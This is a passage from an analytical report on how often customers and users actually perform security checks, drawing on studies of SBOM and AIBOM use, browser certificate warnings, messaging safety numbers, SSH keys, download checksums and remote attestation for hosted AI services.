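Other researchers have counted files instead of asking people. The SESAM project searched 26,823 GitHub repositories for SBOMs that served a real policy, such as managing vulnerabilities, and found them in 0.56%. *Wild SBOMs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) describes about 78,000 unique SBOM files collected from more than 94 million public repositories, or fewer than one file per thousand repositories.

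These counts aren't distorted by people exaggerating their own diligence, but they measure only how often developers publish SBOMs in public code. Commercial suppliers usually send SBOMs privately, if at all, so the counts miss them. The counts also don't show whether anyone reads the SBOMs. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) asserts, without offering data, that organizations outside the software industry receive SBOMs and don't know what to do with them, which fits ENISA's results.

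There seems to be no public study of what customers do with the SBOMs they receive. A supplier that distributes SBOMs through a customer portal could run one. It could count how many customers download each SBOM and, after a serious vulnerability is disclosed, compare how quickly those customers and the others install the fix.

### Why customers don't use the lists

Missing lists are the most obvious cause. In ENISA's survey, 61% of respondents said the availability or quality of suppliers' SBOMs hinders them "quite a lot" or "extremely". Few contracts require an SBOM, so a supplier who ignores a request for one usually risks little.

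The lists that customers receive are often incomplete. Among ENISA's respondents, 27% need SBOMs that cover every layer of components and state what is unknown, while 12% receive them. A third of the SBOM consumers in Stalnaker and colleagues' main survey group complained of poor quality, as did 12% of the producers.

Even a complete list may fail at the matching step because there are two common systems of identifiers. The US National Vulnerability Database uses CPE, in which the Linux kernel is the product "linux_kernel" from the vendor "linux". People choose the official CPE names by hand, so an SBOM generator can't reliably produce them. Newer tools tend to use the package URL (purl), which is the format in the Ward Notes example. A program can construct a purl automatically, but only for software that a package manager distributes. The purl standard also doesn't define how to compare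 two versions, so each scanner has its own method.

*A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of seven scanners on 16 SBOMs with known correct results. Several scanners silently failed on valid files. This is worse than an error message because a scanner reports only the matches it finds, so the customer sees the same empty report whether the software has no known flaws or the scanner didn't recognize the components. The researchers designed the 16 files to probe difficult cases, so the results don't show how often scanners fail on ordinary files. Some developers fixed their tools promptly after hearing of the problems.

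Scanners also raise many false alarms. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) studied 2,414 open-source projects and found that common tools produce reliable SBOMs if they work from lock files. But in a sample of the alerts that scanners raised from accurate SBOMs, 92% were false positives. A scanner flags a whole package even if the program never calls the one function that has the flaw.

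At that rate, a customer with 50 products and 20 alerts for each would have to examine 1,000 alerts to find about 80 that matter. At 15 minutes each, this would take 250 hours, and new alerts would arrive in the meantime.

Most customers can't do this work anyway. Deciding whether an alert is real requires tracing which functions the program calls, and SBOM tools don't do that. *Propagation Model for SSC attacks* (2026) tested several of them on a well-known flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library. The tools could show that the vulnerable component was present, but not whether a program could reach the faulty function. The researchers used dedicated program-analysis tools to check that, including one that works on source code, which buyers of commercial products rarely have.

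The supplier does have the source code, and can send customers a statement of which vulnerabilities actually affect the product, in a format such as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). Among ENISA's respondents, 76% rated such statements important or critical. The statements would save customers a lot of effort, but a customer who relies on them is delegating the check to the supplier and trusting its judgment about its own product.

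Finally, it is often unclear whose job it is to check an SBOM. Security and development teams are the main readers (34% each in ENISA's results), while procurement teams account for 5%. So the people who negotiate with the supplier, and could insist on a better list, are seldom the ones who discover that it is useless. Many respondents also reported a lack of skills or dedicated staff.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

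The Cyber Resilience Act, which becomes fully applicable in December 2027, covers "products with digital elements" sold in the EU. ENISA's summary of the SBOM duty is that a manufacturer must:

- generate an SBOM for every such product, in a commonly used, machine-readable format;
- cover at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the components that the product includes directly;
- keep the SBOM up to date throughout the product's life;
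- use it in the manufacturer's own process for handling vulnerabilities;
- keep it in the technical documentation and give it to market surveillance authorities on request.

The manufacturer doesn't have to publish the SBOM, so the law doesn't depend on customers reading one, and the low rates in ENISA's survey are a weak argument against the law. If the maker of Ward Notes uses its own list to find the flaw in example-zip and releases a fix, every hospital that installs the update benefits, including those that have never heard of SBOMs. The manufacturer is also best placed to act, since customers generally can't repair its software.

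A 2021 US executive order required companies that sell software to the federal government to supply it with software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the software's components. An SBOM helps mainly if the buyer uses it.

The EU's approach has weaknesses too. Manufacturers largely check themselves, and authorities see the SBOM only if they ask. The minimum depth is also shallow. An SBOM for Ward Notes could list example-web and example-log, omit example-zip, and still meet it. CISA's guidance says an SBOM should also include indirect components, but the guidance isn't legally binding.

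The law has already had some effect on producers, as 43% of ENISA's respondents said it had significantly accelerated their investment in SBOM tools. Customers may find SBOMs easier to obtain once every manufacturer has to keep one, though a manufacturer will still be free to refuse to share it.

### AI bills of materials

An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) for an AI product lists the code that loads and runs the model, but may contain nothing about where the model came from. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds this information. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of elements for AIBOMs in May 2026, to be used alongside the ordinary SBOM.

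*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) proposes a smaller set of fields as a starting point. For each dataset, these include its name, version, license, supplier and a hash or other identifier for the exact copy. For each model, they also include who originally trained it and which earlier models it derives from. If somebody discovered that an attacker had tampered with a popular base model, a company with good AIBOMs could look up which of its products derive from that model.

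AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) often lack the information customers need for their checks. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic AIBOM generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. The AIBOMs named datasets for 39% of models and included a safety-risk assessment for 10%. Almost every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 descriptions were meaningful, so a buyer would have learned nothing by checking only that the field was filled in.

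Some of these gaps may exist because the generator missed information that a human reader might have found. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although model cards, the documentation pages that accompany models, commonly describe intended use.

Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest developers of commercial models treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so this information will often be unavailable for the most widely used models. They suggest explicitly recording the missing information as a "known unknown". A hash in an AIBOM is also of little use to customers of a hosted model, because they never receive the file to check against it. An AIBOM describes what a system is made from, so a buyer who wants to know how it behaves still has to test it.

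There is very little evidence that buyers use AIBOMs. None of the 20 machine-learning practitioners whom Stalnaker and colleagues surveyed knew of a format for one, though the survey took place before the main SBOM formats supported AI much, and awareness has probably grown since. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports interviews with ten practitioners, but these covered how they currently trace AI systems and what they expected from a new standard. Friedman and Leiserson, who favor AIBOMs, say that implementation is at an early stage and that the market signals for adoption are immature. They know of more than one major contractor that claims to compile AIBOMs already, but for internal use and possibly in anticipation of government requirements.

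## Certificate warnings and codes compared by hand

A component list helps only customers who fetch and interpret it, whereas a web browser automatically runs a security check on almost every page and involves the user only when the check fails. Browsers are therefore the best source of data on the last factor in the check rate, how often people stop after a failure. Unlike most checks, these fail millions of times a day, mostly for harmless reasons, and Google and Mozilla have counted how often people continued anyway.

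### What the browser checks and what it leaves to the person

When a web address begins with "https", the browser encrypts the connection and requires the site to identify itself. The site does this with a certificate, a signed file that ties a web address to a public key. The signature comes from a certificate authority, an organization that browsers trust to confirm who controls an address. Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, describe the process, which goes roughly like this:

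1. Before anybody visits, the site's operator obtains a certificate from an authority.
2. When a visitor connects, the site's server sends the certificate.
3. The browser tries to build a chain of signatures from that certificate to a root certificate, one of a set already stored on the visitor's device.
4. The browser confirms that the certificate names the address the visitor asked for and hasn't expired.
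5. If everything fits, the page loads. If anything fails, the browser shows a full-page warning and loads none of the site.

Chrome also requires proof that the certificate appears in a public log. This system, called Certificate Transparency, lets a few watchers spot certificates that should not have been issued.

Suppose somebody at an airport opens bank.example, and an attacker who controls the Wi-Fi answers in the bank's place. The attacker can't get a certificate authority to sign a certificate for bank.example, so they have to send a self-signed one or one for a different address. Either way, the browser shows a warning. If the visitor continues, the attacker can read their password and alter the page.

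The same warning can appear if the airport's network has only interrupted the connection to show its own login page. The browser usually can't distinguish these two cases, so it lets the visitor decide whether to continue. A valid certificate doesn't show that the site is honest either, because a fraudster can get one for an address they own.

So the browser handles the evidence, the running and the comparison, and the person only has to stop.

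### Laboratory studies and the 2013 field study

Security researchers used to think that people were very bad at heeding certificate warnings. The best-known evidence was *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine et al., 2009), which surveyed 409 people and found that fewer than half said they would continue past a warning. It then asked 100 participants to look up information in a laboratory. According to *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), 90% of the laboratory participants using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 continued past the warning on a bank's website, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3. On a university library's website, the rates were 95% for Firefox 2, 100% for Internet Explorer 7 and 60% for Firefox 3.

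People behave differently in a laboratory, though. When other researchers repeated the study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 experiment, 53% of all participants continued past a warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own accounts did so.

Akhawe and Felt avoided the problem by counting what people did at home and at work. Firefox and Chrome can send usage statistics to their makers if the user agrees, and the researchers used these reports to record more than 25 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. They counted certificate warnings as well as warnings about sites that Google had listed as spreading malware or phishing (tricking visitors into giving up passwords).

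| Warning | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cells, most people obeyed the warning. This shows that many people heed security warnings, at least those that fill the screen and block the page. Even with Chrome's certificate warning, the exception, people turned back about 30% of the time.

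The data included 16.7 million certificate warnings from Chrome but only 10,976 from Firefox, all from test versions of Firefox. Only about 1% of Firefox users had agreed to send statistics. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people who agree to this also click through more warnings, in which case the true click-through rates would be lower.

These rates are also shares of warnings, not people. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to continue to a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who meets two broken sites, leaves one, and visits the other nine times. She would continue past 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, for the same behavior. Google later tested different rules for how long Chrome should remember a decision, and people obeyed between 56% and 70% of warnings, depending on the rule.

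Users paid at least some attention to what was wrong. In Chrome they continued past 81.8% of warnings about an unknown certificate issuer, but only 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate, possibly because an expired certificate often appears on a site that worked recently and so surprises the user. When Firefox users reached the box for confirming an exception, they unticked the option to make it permanent 21.3% of the time, which suggests that they were still wary. But many decisions were fast. Of the Chrome users who continued, 47% decided within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left decided within 3.5 seconds.

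Technical skill doesn't seem to help. Linux users continued past 18.2% of Firefox's malware warnings, compared with 7.1% for Windows users, and people running Chrome's daily test version continued past 54.8% of its malware warnings. Linux users may have reasoned that most malware doesn't affect them, but they were also more likely to ignore phishing warnings, and Linux gives no protection against phishing. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and nobody tested whether these users were more skilled. Still, an engineer will usually be the one who has to react when an AI provider's hardware report fails, and these results give no reason to expect engineers to heed warnings more than other people do.

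### What redesigning the warning changed

Firefox's certificate warning stopped so many more people than Chrome's that Google tried copying it. In August 2013, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues randomly assigned Chrome users to one of seven versions of the warning and counted 130,754 appearances (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*). People continued past 67.9% of the standard Chrome warnings and 56.1% of the Firefox copies. Since everyone was using Chrome, the difference of about 12 percentage points must come from the warning itself.

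The real Firefox also had a confirmation box that made some people turn back. Allowing for that, Felt and colleagues estimated that design explained 12 to 20 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. The rest had other causes, such as different users or the way each browser remembered exceptions.

Several plausible changes to the warning did little or nothing to stop users from continuing past it. Adding a picture of a policeman staring at the user did not help (68.9% continued), and a picture of a criminal lowered the rate only slightly, to 66.5%. When the warning required an extra click, 98% of those who made the first click also made the second.

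In 2014, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested a larger redesign in *Improving SSL Warnings*. They wanted people to understand the warning or, if that failed, at least to obey it. They wrote a short text without technical terms, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". They also tested the new text in the old layout so they could separate the effects of the wording and the design.

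| Text | Design | Warnings obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording had almost no effect on behavior, but the new design nearly doubled the share of warnings that people obeyed. When Google released the gray version to everyone, that share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't explain much of the improvement.

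But people did not understand the new warning much better. One question in a separate survey, which drew 7,537 responses, asked whether somebody who ignored the error while checking email might get malware on their computer or have a hacker read the email. The second answer is correct, and 49.2% of those who saw the new text chose it, about the same as if they had guessed at random. With the old Chrome text, only 37.7% got it right, so the old wording had misled people.

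This is fairly good news for an assurance scheme, because customers who stop are protected whether or not they can explain why. But someone who doesn't understand a warning can't tell a dangerous one from a harmless one, and will either obey both or ignore both.

There seems to be no newer public count of certificate warnings on this scale. The most recent figures concern a related warning, for sites that offer no encrypted connection and so have no certificate to check. Chrome introduced this warning in 2022 as a setting that users could turn on. Google turned it on for everyone in October 2026, according to *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026).

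Google prepared for the change by cutting the number of warnings. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 95% to 99% of page visits in Chrome already used encryption by about 2020. Even if only 2% of visits were unencrypted, a person who opens 500 pages a week would see ten warnings. Chrome therefore doesn't repeat the warning for an insecure site that the user visits regularly, and it doesn't warn about private addresses such as a home router's settings page. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

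Before turning the warning on for everyone, Google planned to give it to the more than one billion people who had opted in to Chrome's Enhanced Safe Browsing. This shows that an optional protection can be widely adopted, in contrast to Docker's 0.05%. Both settings take one decision, after which the software does the rest, but Docker's customers had to find an environment variable.

### False alarms

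Whether people should obey a certificate warning depends on how often such warnings mark a real attack. Most have mundane causes, but some do mark attacks. Felt and colleagues mention warnings that alerted internet users in Syria to an attack on Facebook's users, and users in China to attacks on Google and GitHub.

Acer and colleagues collected 361 million error reports between April 2016 and March 2017 from Chrome users who volunteered them. They could automatically identify a cause for about two thirds. On Windows, the most common cause was a wrong clock on the user's computer, at 33.5% of reports. If the clock is a month slow, a new certificate appears not to be valid yet. On Android, 35.8% of reports came from servers that failed to send all the certificates in the chain. Schools and companies that inspect their users' traffic also caused errors, as did antivirus programs. One bug in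 Avast produced about 1.5 million warnings a week.

Careless site owners were responsible for about half of the errors with a known cause. Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites whose own mistakes generated the most reports. Acer and colleagues worry that this trains people to click through warnings on important sites, such as those for paying taxes.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular warning is real:

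P(attack | warning) = P(warning | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(warning)

In an invented example, an attacker interferes with one connection in 100 million. The browser catches every attack but also raises a false alarm on one harmless connection in 10,000. Out of 100 million connections, there will be one real attack and about 10,000 false alarms, so the chance that a warning is real is about 1 in 10,000.

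Suppose that obeying a warning takes five minutes, because the person has to give up or find another way to do the task. People have to obey about 10,000 warnings to stop one attack, which takes 833 hours in total. At $20 an hour, that time is worth nearly $17,000. If a typical attack costs its victim a few hundred dollars, people who obey every warning lose more than they save. But obeying is obviously worthwhile for a dissident whose messages could lead to prison.

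The result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. Acer and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 1.54%. At that rate, with the same rate of attacks, only one warning in 1.5 million would be real, and stopping an attack would cost about $2.6 million. They expected their fixes, such as telling users that their clock was wrong instead of showing the standard warning, to replace about 25% of warnings. If all of those were false alarms, the cost in the original example would fall to $12,500.

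Averages also hide large differences between sites. A well-run bank might cause a false alarm on only one connection in 10 million. If attackers were just as active there, one warning in 11 would be real, and users would spend 55 minutes, worth about $18, obeying warnings for each attack stopped. A warning on a bank's website should therefore be taken much more seriously than one on a neglected hobby site. Respondents to Google's survey seemed to have some sense of this, since they rated the danger higher for paying bills than for watching movies, whichever browser's text they saw.

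Nobody knows P(attack). Acer and colleagues couldn't find it in their reports, because an attacker who controls the connection can also block the report. It also changes with how people respond to the warnings. Attacks of this kind may be rare partly because many people obey them. If everybody clicked through, the attack would work far more often and more criminals would try it.

False alarms could also explain why people obeyed malware warnings so much more often than certificate warnings in 2013. Google's list of malware and phishing sites had a negligible rate of false alarms, so continuing was almost always a mistake. The weekly share of people who continued past Chrome's malware warning varied between 11.2% and 24.9%, which fits this explanation. Akhawe and Felt suggest that the share may rise when a well-known site loads something from a listed address, such as an infected advertisement,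 because visitors trust the site and don't believe the warning. The malware warnings also looked different from the certificate warnings, so this evidence isn't proof.

### Hard failures

For some sites, the browser offers no way to continue past a certificate warning, which is called a hard failure. A site can ask for this through HSTS, a standard that lets it tell browsers never to connect to it insecurely. Browser makers can also ship a list of such sites, or use pinning, which means shipping a list of the certificates they expect from particular sites. In 2013, Chrome's lists covered some sites that hold sensitive data, including Google, PayPal and Twitter.

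At the time, 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings were hard failures, which users could not bypass, compared with 1% of Firefox's. The field study's 70.2% rate for Chrome excludes these. Counting all warnings, Chrome users bypassed about 56% (0.8 × 70.2%) and Firefox users about 33%. Hard failures also raised Chrome's published rate by removing from the count warnings on important sites, which people would have been most likely to obey. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this could explain up to 15 percentage points of the gap between the browsers.

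A hard failure raises the stopping factor to nearly 100%, for false alarms as well as real attacks. Someone with a slow clock can click through the warning on a hobby site but can't reach a protected site until somebody fixes the clock. Some people will look for a way around the block. In the *Crying Wolf* laboratory study, participants asked to switch browsers because they found Firefox 3's warning too complicated, even though it could be bypassed. When Docker's certificates expired, Docker itself advised users to get around the failure by turning Content Trust off.

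Hard failures therefore suit checks that rarely fail by accident. By the arithmetic above, a bank with one false alarm in 10 million connections can block visitors without annoying many of them, but a government tax site with an expired certificate would annoy many. Cohere's proxy also produces hard failures, so if Cohere forgot to publish the new expected value after an update, every customer using the proxy would be locked out. Cohere would then face strong pressure to add a "continue anyway" button, and the browser data give a rough idea of how customers would respond to it.

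### Checks that nobody prompts

Everyone in these studies was reacting to an interruption, and people almost never investigate a connection without one. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment that tracked the eyes of 16 people who had been asked to browse normally. None looked at the padlock in the address bar or at the certificate. In another study, browsers displayed an indicator for sites whose owners had passed stricter identity checks. None of the 28 participants clicked on it, and its presence didn't affect their decisions.

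Even people who had just seen a certificate warning rarely looked for more information. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of warnings. Among Firefox users who opened the box for adding an exception, which would override the certificate check, 3% looked at the certificate.

Warnings require people to act only when something seems wrong, which for most Chrome users in 2014 was once a month or less. Checks that people must start themselves require action every time and almost always find nothing. They are also much easier to forget, because nothing appears on the screen. The badge in Cohere's app and Brave's green label are closer to the padlock than to the warning, because a customer would have to notice if they disappeared.

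### Safety numbers in messaging apps

Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. To do this, the sender's phone needs the recipient's public key, which it gets from the company's server. A server that was hacked or run dishonestly could supply its own key instead, read each message and pass it on without either person noticing.

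The defense against swapped keys is a fingerprint, a short code computed from the keys. Signal's version, called a safety number, has 60 digits. The two people open the right screen and compare the digits in person or over the phone. If the digits match, nobody has swapped the keys. Researchers call this an authentication ceremony.

Most people don't manage to verify each other's encryption keys without help. *When SIGNAL Hits the Fan* (Schröder et al., 2016) simulated an attack on 28 computer science students who were using Signal, and 21 of them failed to verify the keys correctly. *Is That You, Alice?* (Vaziripour et al., 2017) gave 36 pairs of participants WhatsApp, Viber or Facebook Messenger and warned them about possible threats. On average, 14% found and completed the authentication ceremony, the steps for checking each other's keys. In another phase, the researchers also told participants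 about the ceremony and why it mattered, and 79% succeeded.

The increase from 14% to 79% suggests that ability is not the main obstacle, since most people can compare two numbers when told to. In ordinary life nobody tells them to, so even 14% probably overestimates how many people do it at home. The ceremony is also slow, taking the instructed pairs about 11 minutes to find and complete. At that speed, somebody with 60 contacts would need 11 hours to verify them all, and the number to be compared changes whenever a contact reinstalls the app.

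People who do compare codes can still get the wrong answer. An attacker can generate many keys and choose one whose code, or fingerprint, resembles the real one, especially at the beginning and end. Tan and colleagues tested this on 661 participants in *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (2017), using eight kinds of fingerprint, including digits, words and pictures. Between 6% and 72% of the simulated attacks succeeded, depending on the format and how participants compared it.

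Signal and WhatsApp can display the fingerprint as a square barcode, which the other person scans. The phone then compares every digit, so a near match fails. But the two people still have to decide to scan the code, and they usually have to be in the same place.

Apple and WhatsApp have since automated the comparison. In 2023 Apple added Contact Key Verification to iMessage. Once a user turns it on, the phone compares the keys it receives with a public log and alerts the user if something is wrong. WhatsApp introduced a similar log the same year, but its check runs only when a user opens the encryption screen for a contact. Apple's users therefore no longer have to start each check and only need to act on alerts, while WhatsApp's users still have to open the screen. There seem to be no public figures on how many people have acted on an alert or opened the screen.

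### SSH keys

SSH is the standard program administrators and developers use to log in to remote machines. The first time a user connects to a machine, SSH displays the fingerprint of that machine's key and prompts the user to confirm the connection. The user is supposed to compare the fingerprint with one obtained from the administrator, but can just type "yes". SSH then saves the key. On every later connection, it automatically compares the machine's key with the saved one and, by default, blocks the connection if the key has changed.

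SSH enforces a check on every connection except the first. A user who accepted an attacker's key on the first connection would get a warning only when the real machine later answered. Good measurements of what users do on that first connection are hard to find. Gutmann's article *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (2011) has a one-word abstract, "No", but it offers anecdotes from administrators rather than a measured rate.

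Newer versions of SSH let the user paste in the expected fingerprint instead of typing "yes", and the program then compares it with the server's. This removes the risk of misreading the fingerprint, but the user still needs the right one. A company can avoid the prompt for its own machines by installing their keys on every employee's computer in advance.

### Checksums on downloads

Some websites print a checksum, a hash of the file that is often 64 characters long, next to a download link. The user downloads the file, computes its hash, usually by typing a command, and compares it with the checksum. This helps mainly when the file comes from a different server than the web page, because an attacker who can change both the file and the page will replace the checksum too.

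In *Towards Usable Checksums* (2018), Cherubini, Meylan and colleagues asked 40 participants to download programs and verify the checksums, and tracked their eye movements. For one program, the researchers supplied a corrupted file whose checksum resembled the correct one. More than a third of the participants did not notice the mismatch, even though they had been told to compare the checksums and had just done so.

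The researchers then wrote a Chrome extension that finds the checksum on the page, computes the hash of the downloaded file and warns the user if they differ. *A Study on the Use of Checksums for Integrity Verification of Web Downloads* (2020) reports a four-month trial with 134 people who used the extension in everyday life. The extension significantly reduced human errors and covered more downloads than people would have checked by hand.

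The extension rarely had anything to check, however, because only 0.01% of the websites in the sample that linked to programs provided a checksum. Software can compare checksums and warn users, but at that rate even a perfect extension on every computer would protect visitors to only one such site in 10,000.

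## Hardware reports that show what an AI service is running

Customers of a hosted AI service never receive the software that handles their prompts, so they can't verify it with a checksum as they could a downloaded file. Remote attestation instead gives them a signed hardware report, like the one Cohere's proxy examines, which a program on the customer's side can verify before sending any data. Some services build that program into every user's app or device, while others publish instructions and leave customers to run the check themselves.

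### How the check works

Suppose a clinic wants an AI service to summarize a patient's letter, and the service runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The clinic's client program generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The server's processor prepares a report. It contains hashes of the loaded software, the patch level of the processor's firmware, and whether debugging is on.
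3. The report also has a 64-byte field that software inside the TEE can fill. The software uses it for a hash that covers the nonce and a public key. The matching secret key exists only inside the TEE.
4. The processor signs the report with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
5. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, much as a browser does for a website.
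6. The verifier confirms that the report contains the right nonce, that the patch level is recent enough and that debugging is off. It then compares each software hash with a reference value.
7. If everything matches, the client encrypts the letter so that only the holder of the secret key can read it, and sends it.

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which sign their own reports. If nobody verifies the GPU's report, the letter may lose its protection when it leaves the main processor. Cohere's check covers both chips. In May 2026 the registry *Is private inference real yet?* listed models hosted by another provider, Chutes, whose reports included no GPU evidence.

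Each step blocks a different attack:

| Step skipped | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Fresh nonce | Reuse an old report from a machine they once broke into |
| Signature | Make up a report with any hashes they like, without owning a TEE |
| Patch level | Run old firmware with a known flaw, and use the flaw to read data |
| Debug setting | Read the TEE's memory with debugging tools |
| Software hashes | Run software that copies every prompt, on genuine hardware |
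| Key in the report | Pass on a genuine report from another machine, but give the client their own key |

A verifier that skips one of these steps can still return a pass, and the user sees the same screen either way.

Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's service for summarizing private messages before launch and found two of these faults. First, the service's reports contained nothing from the client, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could have saved its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere and shown the same report to every user from then on. Normally, stealing the keys for one connection exposes only that connection. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, now includes a random number from each connection in the report.

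The second fault was in how WhatsApp checked the patch level. It took the number from the firmware itself, so compromised old firmware could have reported an up-to-date number. The app now reads the level from an AMD-signed certificate and rejects anything below a minimum.

Even a client that performs every step will miss whatever the hardware didn't hash. A malicious insider could have used one of WhatsApp's unmeasured settings to load extra code. The processor also didn't measure the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system, so an attacker who controlled the host could have used them to add a fake device with access to the TEE's memory. The report would have looked valid in both cases. Meta fixed these problems too. It fully resolved 16 of the audit's issues, partly resolved four, and left eight minor ones unresolved.

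Sometimes a report accurately describes insecure software. In May 2026 the registry found that the models the provider RedPill listed under Phala's name ran on a developer version of the operating system, which let the operator log in remotely with full privileges. A customer's client could have refused to connect, but no check could have made the service private.

### Apple's devices

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests too demanding for the models on a phone or laptop. The user's device runs the verifier, so software missing from Apple's public log never receives a readable prompt.

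The check runs without anyone having to turn it on. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that the device automatically selects whether to use PCC without telling the user, and that even summarizing an email requires PCC. The check therefore protects people who don't know that their email has gone to a remote server.

Dittmar and colleagues also reverse-engineered the client software on a Mac and an iPhone and found that the program that sends requests to PCC also validates the servers' reports. This is better evidence than Apple's own description. However, in their experiments they altered the tokens that authorize a request, not the hardware report, so the results don't show how a device reacts to a bad report.

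The token experiments revealed some differences between Apple's documents and its servers' behavior. Apple calls one kind of token "one-time", but the researchers could use the same token two to five times. The servers also failed to validate the signature on another kind, although Apple's published source code includes that check. These faults mainly affect Apple's control over who uses the service, but they also show that a running service may not perform a check that appears in its published source code.

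In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers, using Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple also said the new servers would get the full set of protections gradually over a summer preview, so passing the check during those months may have meant less than passing it on Apple's own hardware.

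Under Apple's design, the check should run on close to 100% of requests. But Apple makes the device, writes the verifier and publishes the reference values, so a user who suspects Apple itself gains little from the check unless outside researchers inspect the logged software. Apple has also delegated one part of the checking to an auditor. *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025) includes Ernst & Young's examination of Apple's controls over setting up PCC servers.

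### Cohere's proxy

In Cohere's Model Vault, how much of the check the customer's proxy performs depends on the server's processor. On AMD machines, the proxy sends the nonce, receives the raw report and checks it on the customer's own computer. It relies on an outside verifier only for the GPU, whose measurements Nvidia compares with its own signed reference values.

On Intel machines, an Intel service called Trust Authority checks the report and issues a signed token if everything matches. The proxy verifies Intel's signature and the policy that Intel applied. The customer must then trust Intel's service as well as its chip, but doesn't have to take Cohere's word. Tokens last a few minutes, so an attacker who stole a TEE's keys could reuse an old token only until it expired.

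Customers who worry about Intel's Trust Authority service can check it too. Cohere points them to another Intel product, which supplies hardware reports showing that the service was running unmodified code. This check is also optional, and customers probably run it very rarely.

Cohere's customers get the reference values from signed releases in a public repository. The company says anyone can rebuild its code and get the same hashes. The proxy also verifies the signature on each release before it accepts new reference values, a kind of package check that pip does not do.

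The proxy is Cohere's own software, though, so a customer who installs it without inspecting it is trusting Cohere's download instead of its servers. This is still an improvement, because Cohere can change its servers at any time, while the proxy stays on the customer's machine, where an engineer can examine it and control when it changes.

### Client libraries

Tinfoil's client library and WhatsApp's app also verify the report before they open a session. As with Apple's devices, the customer doesn't have to do anything, but the check protects only people who use a client that runs it. A developer who sends requests to the same service with ordinary web tools may skip the check without noticing.

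Tinfoil also offers a chat website, where the browser performs the check, according to Tinfoil's *Launch HN*. A browser normally downloads a page's code on each visit, so a hacked or dishonest website could send one particular visitor a page without the check. This is harder to do with an installed app or a fixed version of a library.

Customers can write the verifier themselves. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* describes one such verifier, a proxy for Venice, which resells access to AI models. The proxy verifies the report from an Intel TEE, encrypts each prompt on the user's machine and works with existing AI tools. Venice's own network receives only encrypted text.

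Bednar then audited what a passing report established, which was less than "private inference" suggests:

- The client's encryption ends at a gateway, which passes the prompt on to other machines. The gateway checks their reports, but on Venice's route it records a failure without blocking the request.
- The gateway runs a developer version of its operating system and builds some of its code at startup, so the report doesn't identify the exact program.
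- The operator may be able to log in to the gateway with full privileges. The report doesn't reveal whether anyone has set this up.
- The measurements don't cover the software that serves the model or the model's weights.

The proxy blocks the connection if the gateway's report is wrong, but nothing blocks it if the next machine's report is wrong, so the second check is optional. The measurements don't cover the model's weights, so a customer who wants to know which model is answering has to test its outputs.

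Bednar still considers this much better than a provider's promise not to keep logs, which seems right. But the encrypted route doesn't properly support tool calls, the structured requests that AI agents use to run other programs. They work for a few exchanges and then break, so developers who need agents have a strong reason to use the unencrypted route.

### Reports the customer has to fetch

Some services offer a report at a separate web address and leave the customer to do the rest. Phala's *Attestation Report* tells customers to generate a nonce, request the report and carry out six steps:

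1. Verify the signed hardware evidence with Intel's certificates.
2. Confirm that it covers the nonce and the service's public keys.
3. Verify a second signature, which ties those keys to the running software.
4. Confirm that the software's identity matches the one on the receipts that come with responses.
5. Confirm that the report hasn't expired.
6. "For production policy", confirm that the source code is the release the customer trusts.

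An application can send prompts without doing any of these steps. A customer who stops after step 5 knows that a particular program is running in a genuine TEE, but needs step 6 to learn what that program does, including whether it keeps a copy of the prompts. In Phala's sample report, the source-code section gives a repository and a version but leaves the hash of the finished program blank, so the customer would have to find the link between the source code and the program elsewhere in the evidence.

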